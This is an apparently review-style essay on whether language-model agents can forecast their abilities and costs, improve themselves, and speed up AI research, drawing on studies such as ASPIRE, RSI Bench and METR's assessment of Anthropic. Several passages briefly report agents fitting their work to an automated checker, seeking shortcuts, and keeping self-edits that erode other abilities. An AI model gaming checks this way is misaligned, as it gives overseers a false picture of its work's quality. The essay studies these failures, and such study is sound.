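The simplest decision a forecast can guide is whether to attempt a task. Before attempting each problem in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose whether to solve it or delegate it. Every model chose to solve more problems than it could solve correctly, and some delegated almost none.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn $0.50 per contract offered. The model's earlier decisions, its work and the results stayed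 in the prompt, so it could learn from them although its weights didn't change.

Some models learned to be more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models that improved were only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. They made money mainly by turning down more of the contracts they already rated as less promising.

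The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. If a model gives itself an 80% chance on a contract when its real chance is 40%, then on average it expects to gain $0.60 (0.8 − 0.2) but loses $0.20 (0.4 − 0.6). Even after nine contracts, every model forecast success more than half the time.

This experiment comes close to a fair test of self-inspection. Barkan and colleagues used 512 random series of contracts, so the first and ninth contracts were about equally hard, and the main difference was that the model had a record of its earlier work by the ninth. That record also contained earlier tasks and solutions, which might have helped in other ways. A version that kept these but removed the results would show how much the information about past failures helped. The agents used their record only to decide which contracts to accept, and could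 not practise the tasks they predicted they would fail.

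## Language models tracking their tokens, time and money

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, a successful contract paid $1 regardless of how much computation the work took. But computation costs somebody money for most agents, so an agent that takes on a task also has to decide how much to spend on it.

### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard way of making this decision, called rational metareasoning, in a series of works that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). A further computation is worth doing if it is expected to improve the agent's choice by more than it costs. In symbols,

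VOC(c) = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b′)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b) − cost(c)

VOC is the value of computation c. The agent's current beliefs are b, and its beliefs after the computation are b′. U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, and E is the average over the possible results of the computation.

Suppose an agent has two possible repairs for a program and can submit only one. A repair that works is worth $10. Repair A has a 60% chance of working and repair B, independently, has a 50% chance. If the agent stops thinking now, it should submit A, which is worth $6 on average. It could instead spend $0.50 on a test that shows for certain whether B works. Half the time B works, and the agent submits it and gets $10. Otherwise it submits A, still worth $6 on average. The average across both cases is $8, so the test has a value of 8 − 6 − 0.50 = $1.50. The agent should skip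 the test if it cost $3, because its value would then be −$1. It should also skip the test if A were certain to work, because no result could then change its choice.

Suppose the agent has to install some software for another $0.50 before it can run the test. Installing the software reveals nothing about either repair, so an agent that judges one step at a time will value it at −$0.50 and stop. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also counts the best later computations and their costs, which makes the installation worth $1. But looking further ahead takes computation too, so many programs judge one step at a time, which works well when each further step is worth less than the one before.

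Russell (2013) tested the rule on the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from about 1990 that went online in 2013. His program kept examining the position with the highest net value and moved when none was worth examining. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, and it examined about a sixtieth as many positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the reduction came from choosing which ones to examine. The count leaves out the work of calculating net values, and eight games is a very small sample.

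### What a language model can observe

A language model can roughly estimate how much it has written from the text in its input. It can't determine how many minutes a test took, what the provider charges, or how close it is to a spending limit unless the harness, the software that runs the model, adds this information to the input. The same is true of the space left in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

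A model that counted only the tokens it writes would miss most of what an agent's task costs. An agent calls its language model many times during a task, and each call normally sends the whole conversation again. If the agent opens a file of 5,000 tokens and then makes 20 more calls, that file adds 100,000 tokens of input. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rereading earlier text was still the largest cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programming work.

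### Does it help to show an agent its budget?

The simplest remedy is to state the budget in the prompt or display what remains after each step. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a running display called Budget Tracker on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. After each search or page visit, the harness showed the agent how many of each it had used and had left. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take persistent searching.

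| Budget display | Limit on each tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

The display seems to have improved how the agent used its searches. With the same limit of ten, the agent with the display spent more, which could explain its better score, but the agent with a limit of 30 and no display spent even more and answered fewer questions correctly than the agent with the display. The difference of 2.3 points is not large, since Gemini's scores on this benchmark varied by about a point between runs, but the display also raised the average score of all three models tested on all three search benchmarks.

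Besides the numbers, Budget Tracker provided initial advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and each update included an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. Liu and colleagues did not test a version with equally long but irrelevant text, so the effect of the numbers alone is unknown.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues included such a version in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026). They asked the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B to repair short Python functions. After each attempt, the harness reported how many tests the program passed. In some versions, it ended the run at 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The neutral sentence said that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Each row of the table covers 136 tasks, each run four times.

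| Cap | Sentence in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| None | States a budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Enforced | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Enforced | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
| Enforced | States the budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Announcing the cap raised the success rate by 4.4 points over saying nothing, but a neutral sentence mentioning an evaluation raised it by 7.2, so the first gain does not show that announcing the cap helps. The reason for the gains is unknown. Nabi and colleagues suspect that any added sentence would raise the success rate, but they tried only one neutral sentence, and mentioning an evaluation may itself have changed the model's behaviour. A running countdown did no better than a neutral message shown equally often, with 58.0% of tasks solved against 58.7%.

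These results don't necessarily contradict those from web search. A model with two attempts has little to plan, whereas an agent with ten searches can choose between following a lead and starting over. An agent can also count its searches, but it has to guess how many tokens its next attempt will use. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds to see whether this difference matters.

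Some models may need training before a budget display is useful to them. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a model with nine billion weights and without such training stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. After reinforcement learning in which they were shown their total and remaining budgets, agents succeeded more often within limits on steps, tokens or calls to other programs, and used more of their budgets on harder tasks.

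An agent can spend little and still get the task wrong. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests both whether agents stay within a limit and whether they spend well, using 304 tasks in which every action has a price and the best choice of tool depends on the evidence so far.

### Forecasting the bill

To plan its resource use, an agent also has to estimate what a task will need. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 real software problems. Each agent could explore the code and run commands, but had to give an estimate instead of fixing the problem. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate its use.

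Forecasting the cost of a task was sometimes more expensive than doing the task. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, but the forecasts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

Cost is hard to forecast partly because of the tasks themselves. When the same model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much, so no forecast made in advance could be right about every run.

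A forecast can improve as the work proceeds. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They first recorded each model working without a budget limit, then replayed the record and asked the model at every turn to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible.

The models were too optimistic on every kind of task. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In the warehouse task, they often predicted the remaining cost no better than a simple rule that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far.

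Even these late warnings could save money. Ending each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for a forecast at every turn, so the net savings would be smaller.

Lin and colleagues also trained a model with seven billion weights to make such forecasts for the puzzles. Its accuracy at judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its cost ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Other forecasters trained on either puzzles or web searches kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on the other task.

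A harness can also forecast an agent's token use without asking the agent. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this with small statistical models, which need no additional calls to a language model. They were trained on records of earlier runs, including how much text each step added to the input of later calls. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, TokenCast's average error before work began was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecast. During the work, the errors were 80,000 and 126,000 tokens. Across six agents and four benchmarks, TokenCast was no better overall than the best competing method at the start, but its error was 28% lower on average once the agent had completed some steps.

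*Scout Before You Route* (2026) describes another outside forecaster, which reads the internal activity of a small language model as it processes a question. Using its cost forecasts reduced spending without lowering accuracy on eight of nine datasets.

### Matching effort to difficulty

Developers can also train a model to spend less where reasoning adds little. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward:

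reward = log P(correct answer with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.01 and the reasoning takes 100 tokens, the total penalty is 1. If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the gain is about 2.2 and the reward is 1.2. If it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the gain is only about 0.12 and the reward is −0.88.

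The training resembles STaR, but it selects reasoning by this reward instead of by correctness alone. The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question, and a program keeps those with above-average rewards. After five rounds, Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.5% of test questions correctly using an average of 146 tokens, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens for STaR.

A model could achieve this by reasoning less about everything. To check, De Sabbata and colleagues separated questions that the model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. The trained models wrote less on the easy questions, by up to about half, and the difference was larger than with STaR. They had learned, at least roughly, to adjust how much they reasoned to the question. But only the training program calculated the value of the reasoning, because the calculation requires the correct answer, so in use the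 model relies on habits it learned in training.

Agents on long tasks match their effort to difficulty much less closely. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens agents used on each problem with experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need to solve it. The rank correlation was 0.32, and 11.1% of the problems rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Some of this mismatch is reasonable, since what is hard for a programmer may be easy for a model.

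Bai and colleagues also made comparisons that don't depend on human ratings. The eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that they all solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens per problem. When a model attempted one problem several times, success peaked at a moderate cost and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models more often went back to view and edit the same files. Under Russell and Wefald's rule, an agent should stop once further steps are unlikely to improve the result, but these agents often continued.

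Several companies let users choose an effort setting, such as low or high, which changes how much a model reasons. The user chooses this setting before the model has assessed how hard the task is. Other settings leave more of the decision to the model. With Anthropic's "adaptive thinking", for example, Claude decides how much to reason about each request.

### Saving on one task or investing in learning

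An agent that stops a hopeless run early saves tokens, but it may start the next similar task just as badly prepared. Learning often requires the opposite decision, to spend more now so that later tasks will cost less or go better. If the only benefit is lower cost, then

net saving = number of later tasks × tokens saved on each − tokens spent now

Suppose an agent could write a testing tool for 200,000 tokens that would save 15,000 tokens on each later task. After 10 tasks it would be 50,000 tokens behind, but after 20 it would be 100,000 ahead. An agent that considered only its current task would never write the tool, just as the agent with two repairs would never install its software if it looked only one step ahead. A strict token limit on each task would also keep the agent from writing the tool.

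De Sabbata and colleagues made this kind of investment when they trained Llama-3.1-8B. By a rough calculation from their settings, the model wrote about 57,000 pieces of reasoning during training, totaling about 11 million tokens. The trained model then used about 107 fewer tokens per answer than the untrained model did when prompted to reason. It would therefore have to answer about 100,000 questions to save as many tokens as it wrote in training, not counting the computation for fine-tuning or the savings from shorter prompts. A widely used model would soon reach that number, but the researchers, rather than the model, decided that the training was worth doing.

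To make such decisions itself, a system would have to compare what it learns with what the learning costs. One simple measure is

progress per unit of cost = gain in competence / tokens spent on practice

Suppose a million tokens of practice at one skill would raise an agent's success rate by 0.10, while 200,000 tokens at another would raise it by 0.06. Practice at the first skill produces a larger total gain, but practice at the second produces three times as much gain per token.

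None of the agents in the budget experiments above makes this comparison. They use their measurements to handle the present task, not to choose what to practise next. The success-story algorithm comes closer because it counts time spent on learning, but it can judge a change only after spending time on it. The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* favours cheaper work on tasks. Csaky's proposal to weigh progress against cost has not been tested.

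Such an agent would also need to know roughly how many similar tasks will follow to decide whether the testing tool is worth writing. A language model can't observe this, just as it can't observe the time, so the harness would have to supply an estimate or keep a record of past tasks from which the agent could make one.

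## ASPIRE, a test of learning from a vague goal

A learner often has to start before it knows which tasks it is preparing for. The piano student may only want to "play better", and has to decide that this means practising her sight-reading. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aspire*, built a benchmark for this situation. They observe that people often start from a goal as vague as "become a better physicist", and then have to interpret it, find the gaps in their abilities, decide how to learn, and determine whether they have improved.

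In the systems described so far, people did at least part of this work in advance. ARISE, for example, received its training tasks and five named capabilities from its designers. ASPIRE leaves much more to the agent:

1. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language and no information about the tasks that will test it.
2. It decides what the goal requires and chooses data and a method of improvement. It can train a model's weights or edit a harness.
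3. It constructs its own training signal and its own test of progress, and decides when to run that test.
4. Wu and colleagues score the resulting system on a hidden set of 520 items, written by experts and covering six goals.

Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* profiles a benchmark of the same name, whose task is more explicit than ASPIRE's. The agent gets a small language model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's performance on a given benchmark. It can train the model however it likes, but the measure of success is given, whereas an agent in ASPIRE first has to decide what to measure.

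The agents that Wu and colleagues tested routinely completed the cycle of training a model or editing a harness, but seldom gained much from it. Weight changes produced few improvements, and those were unstable. The best harness any agent produced scored below the human-engineered Qwen-Agent. Evidently, an agent can choose its own data, train on it and test itself without getting noticeably better at what it set out to learn.

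### Which failures are failures of self-inspection?

Wu and colleagues found that agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal and relied on their own narrow tests. Some also kept searching and training until they lost earlier gains.

An agent may train on the wrong data because it misunderstands the goal or because it misjudges its own abilities, and only the second is a failure of self-inspection. Suppose an agent that wants to become a better physicist practises thousands of questions about formulas, but the hidden test items ask it to design experiments. If it didn't realise that physicists design experiments, it misunderstood the goal, and even a perfect record of its competence at formulas wouldn't correct this. If it knew that experiments mattered but wrongly believed it was already good at designing them, it misjudged itself.

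Trusting a narrow test is a clear failure of self-inspection, because the agent bases its decisions on a bad measurement of its own progress. A narrow test can also hide a misunderstanding of the goal. An agent that thinks physics consists of formulas will probably write a test about formulas. Its score will rise as it practises them, and the test won't reveal the misunderstanding.

An agent can lose earlier gains in two ways. Its test may miss the decline, which is a failure of self-inspection, or the test may detect the decline but the agent keeps the newer version anyway, which is a bad decision despite a sound measurement. An archive of old versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, lets the agent go back, but it still needs a test good enough to identify the best version.

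ASPIRE's final score doesn't separate these causes, and an agent could also fail because it is bad at training models. An experiment could isolate self-inspection by keeping the vague goal but showing some agents their hidden-test score, as a single number, whenever they tested themselves. If those agents did much better than the others, poor self-measurement would be a large part of the problem.

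### Vague goals and named benchmarks

In a separate experiment, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026, *RSI-Env*) compared more and less precise goals. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, to improve itself over ten rounds of up to three hours each, starting with a very simple harness. The model could edit the harness, train its weights or do both, and each new version carried out the next round.

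In one condition, the agent had to choose what to improve. In another, it received the broad goal of improving its reasoning, its use of knowledge or its use of tools. In the last, it received the name of a benchmark and could request feedback on it. The table shows the percentage of items solved on three benchmarks. Each broad-goal result is for the goal that matches the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | No direction | Broad goal | Named benchmark |
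|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 12.4 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0 | 77.2 | 88.0 | 65.6 |

When the benchmark was named, results were the best in mathematics and command-line work but by far the worst on factual questions. Each condition was run only once, and some of the differences are tiny. The rise from 53.3 to 56.7 in mathematics amounts to three more correct answers out of 90. The agent trying to improve at using tools also scored 70.0 in mathematics, ten points more than the agent working on the mathematics benchmark itself. The experiment therefore can't establish how much a vague goal hurts performance.

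Qu and colleagues' controller accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better. The agent had no named benchmark, so it had to write its own tests, which were its only protection against a harmful change.

The agent with the knowledge goal shows that such tests can miss losses in other abilities. It first edited its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0 to 85.0. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained on them, and the score rose to 88.0. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ended at 53.0, down from 65.2, and its Terminal-Bench score fell from 12.4 to 5.6, although its instructions told it to preserve its other abilities. To notice these losses, it would have had to test abilities it wasn't trying to improve.

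### Why self-made tests mislead

Chance can mislead an agent even if its test covers the right material. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 50-question test. It tries ten edits to its harness, none of which has any effect, and keeps the version with the highest score. On average, that version will score about 61%, an apparent gain of 11 points. On new questions, it would score about 50%.

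An agent may also neglect to test the right thing. *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that no agent began suitable checks unasked in any of 18 runs. When the harness supplied a checker, the agents left the checking to it and fitted their work to what it measured.

An agent can sometimes discover that its test has stopped being useful. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights. It began by finding the subject where the model looked weakest on an internal test and adding training data for it. In later rounds, this drove the internal score to record highs, while the score on an external test stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then started looking for changes that might improve the external score even if they lowered the internal one. This is fairly advanced self-inspection, since the system revised its measure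 of progress as well as its training. But it needed the external score to discover the problem, and an agent in ASPIRE doesn't have an external score.

*S3Gym* (2026), a related benchmark, tests whether models can judge their own moves in seven text-based games. With each move, the model estimates how many points the move will earn. The benchmark hides the real points, so the model must rely on its own estimates to decide which experience to reuse. Seven models made 116,117 moves. Their estimates were right about whether a move would earn anything 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies, but only 50% of the time in a game based on chess. The higher figures are less impressive than they look because many moves earn nothing.

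Models that judged their moves more accurately didn't go on to improve more (the correlation was −0.01). *S3Gym* interprets its results to mean that recognising a good move isn't enough, because a model must also turn that knowledge into a better way of playing. That may be true, but each measurement of improvement was based on tests of only three games, so noise could easily have hidden a modest relationship.

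In another experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on its own games for 19 rounds. Its score in a game about trust rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there through the remaining rounds. A single comparison with the original model would have revealed the loss, but training continued.

### A self-test that rejected a false gain

Self-testing can work when people design the test carefully. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, had a language model with 27 billion weights carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as cleaning a knife and putting it away. Between periods of work, which Fan and colleagues call days, the agent had a "night" to examine its record and edit its own weights:

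1. The agent reads the log of 128 practice episodes and looks for a recurring failure.
2. It writes a short program that changes some of its weights.
3. The harness runs the edited and unedited versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It reports the difference, and labels it as noise if it is within two standard errors.
4. If the agent wants to keep an edit, it can request one final comparison on 256 tasks that were unavailable to it all night. It then keeps or withdraws the edit.

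On the second night, the agent found that 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had produced no action. In those steps, it had reasoned until it reached the limit of 512 tokens per reply. After several failed attempts, it found an edit that made such steps less common, and the final comparison confirmed this. On new tasks, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original, and used about 8% fewer tokens per episode.

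A gain of 3.6 points is hard to detect. An agent that tested the two versions on separate sets of tasks would need about 1,500 tasks per version for the gain to reach two standard errors. Fan and colleagues therefore told the agent to tune its edits using the share of wasted steps, which it could measure much more precisely, and to use task completion as a check.

The agent withdrew its edits on the other three nights. On the fourth, it completed more tasks in its practice tests but no more of the reserved tasks. It concluded that it had probably overfitted to the practice tasks and left its weights unchanged.

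This agent had several advantages over one in ASPIRE. Its goal was clear, the simulation reported whether it had completed each task, and its practice tasks were similar to those in the final evaluation. Fan and colleagues also designed the paired comparisons and set aside the reserved tasks, so the agent didn't have to invent a trustworthy test. Control of its learning was still partly intrinsic, because it chose what to repair and made the final decision. A smaller model in the same family, with nine billion weights, had the same tests available but edited itself without successfully running any, and its edit failed the final comparison.

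The main results compare the edited agent with the original, so they show that the edit helped but not how much the testing contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with an agent that edited its weights just as often but chose which changes to keep without testing them.

### Do newer models do better?

There don't seem to be any published ASPIRE scores for the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but Qu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older model, to improve Qwen3.8-27B. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own direction, it raised the smaller model's scores in science and mathematics by 5.6 and 6.7 points. The broad knowledge goal left the SimpleQA score unchanged, and the broad tool-use goal lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 12.4 to 9.0. The smaller model did better on both benchmarks when it worked on itself.

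GPT-6 Astra spent four to seven hours on each run, while Qwen3.8-27B used about 25 to 29 of the 30 hours available. Qu and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain the results. GPT-6 Astra was measuring another system's progress, so its results are only weak evidence of how well it would inspect itself.

The newest models have taken a test with explicit goals. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, report results on 45 tasks in AI research. Each agent receives a working baseline and a validation script, which it can run as often as it likes, and the benchmark then scores its work on a hidden test:

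score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%.

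These agents knew the goal and could test their progress, so vagueness alone seems unlikely to explain the poor results on ASPIRE. Yi and Gosai found that agents often stopped too early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. An agent with a vague goal could make all of these mistakes and also misread the goal. But a perfect score may be unattainable on some tasks, so a score of 30% doesn't mean an agent did 30% of what it could have done.

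### The Grow-AI proposal

ASPIRE scores only the system that an agent ends up with. *The Next Question After Turing's Question* (Tugui, 2025) proposes examining the process of self-evaluation as well. Its GROW-AI test (Growth and Realization of Autonomous Wisdom) is meant to assess whether machines can "grow up". The test has six criteria, ranging from physical and intellectual growth to wisdom, each with its own game.

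The game for self-evaluation is called "Your Own Judge". The AI system monitors itself while it works, explains what went wrong, proposes alternatives, and then applies one and confirms that it helped. It records all this in an "AI Journal", along with the resources it used, comparisons between versions and any side effects. Human evaluators give each part a mark from 1 to 3, and the overall score is

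0.30 × monitoring + 0.25 × analysis + 0.20 × alternatives + 0.25 × improvement

To pass, a system needs an overall score of 2.4 and at least 2.0 on every part. Suppose it gets 2.8 for monitoring, 2.6 for analysis, 2.4 for alternatives and 2.0 for improvement. It passes with an overall score of 2.47, although it only just meets the minimum for improvement. The same system would probably do badly on ASPIRE, where a good explanation of a failure earns no credit unless it leads to a higher score.

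Grading the process could help show where an agent went wrong, which a final score can't do. An evaluator might see from the journal that the agent understood its goal but tested itself on too few questions. But the agent writes the journal itself, so if it misjudges its progress, it may convincingly describe improvement that never happened. Hidden tests like ASPIRE's would be a useful check on the journal.

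Tugui set the weights himself and expects to revise them once there are data. He calls the paper a draft proposal rather than an empirical validation, and reports no scores for any AI system.

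## AI systems that speed up AI research

The agents in RSI Bench worked on research problems that people had set as a test. AI companies also use agents to build their next models. These agents write code, run experiments, design training methods and make computation more efficient. If better models speed up the research that produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. Measuring this is harder than measuring one agent's progress, because the system that is learning is a whole company, including its researchers, models and computers.

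### Making computation cheaper

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine works in a similar way, but it edits its own harness rather than other programs.

Some of those programs help run AI. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of work in data centres and the FlashAttention kernel, low-level code that helps language models relate the tokens of a text to one another. Such improvements can reduce the cost of training and running language models, including the ones AlphaEvolve uses.

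Suppose such an improvement saves 1% on a training run that costs $100 million. The company can spend the $1 million on more experiments, and some may lead to further savings. If none do, later models will be slightly cheaper to train, but research won't keep getting faster.

AlphaEvolve measures resource use whenever its test times a program, but people choose the program and write the test. It usually changes only a single function or a short piece of code, so each test is quick. Testing a new language model design takes much longer because it requires training a model.

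### Designing architectures, data and training algorithms

Xu and colleagues built ASI-Evolve for these slower experiments, each of which can take tens to hundreds of hours of GPU time. It works in a cycle:

1. The system picks some of its earlier attempts from a database and looks up related advice in a "cognition base", a collection of notes from human research. For the architecture task, the notes came from 100 papers.
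2. A language model writes a new program and explains the idea behind it.
3. Another component runs the experiment and scores the result. It can use time limits and quick tests to reject bad candidates early.
4. An "analyzer" reads the full logs and writes a short report on what happened and why. The report goes into the database for later rounds.

Xu and colleagues applied this to three parts of AI development. The system designed forms of linear attention. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work with standard attention but only doubles it with linear attention. The other two tasks were to clean the text used for pretraining and to design algorithms for reinforcement learning.

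| What ASI-Evolve designed | Compared with | Gain in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DeltaNet, designed by people | 0.97 points for the best design |
| Training data | The original data | 3.96 points on average, and more than 18 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
| Training algorithm | GRPO, a widely used method | Up to 12.5, 11.67 and 5.04 points on three mathematics benchmarks |

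The gain in architecture is nearly three times that of a recent improvement by people, though it looks small. Achieving it took 1,773 rounds and 1,350 candidates, 105 of which beat DeltaNet. With so many candidates, luck probably accounts for part of the best one's lead. The figures for training algorithms are the largest gains on each benchmark, so a typical new algorithm probably gained less. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so 11.67 points there equals three and a half more correct answers.

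ASI-Evolve uses its own results to decide what to try next, so it inspects its progress in a limited sense. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the cognition base mainly helped the system improve faster at the start, while the rule for picking earlier attempts had more effect on whether it kept improving. People chose that rule, the three research problems and the measure of success. The cycle does not retrain the language model that writes the programs, so a better architecture would help ASI-Evolve only if somebody used it to build a new model.

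### Measuring activity

AI companies can most easily count how much work their models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. In September, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

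Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Suppose a project used to take ten hours, six of them coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, those six hours shrink to 45 minutes and the project takes 4.75 hours, so the researcher can complete about twice as many projects.

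Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated from the code figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in the year, METR gained access to much better data. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

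The data also covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

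| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could still fit a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models therefore matter for judging whether the change is lasting.

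The estimate applies only to tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely these scores track real-world ability. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. Any such ratio also assumes that a point on the index represents as much progress now as it did two years ago, which may not be true.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

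### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the extra unit. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

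AI would have to speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two to have this effect. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half the progress. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

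Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI may now need to make researchers about ten times as productive to maintain the doubled pace.

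Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure of ten, but staff reports are poor evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Cotra also acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

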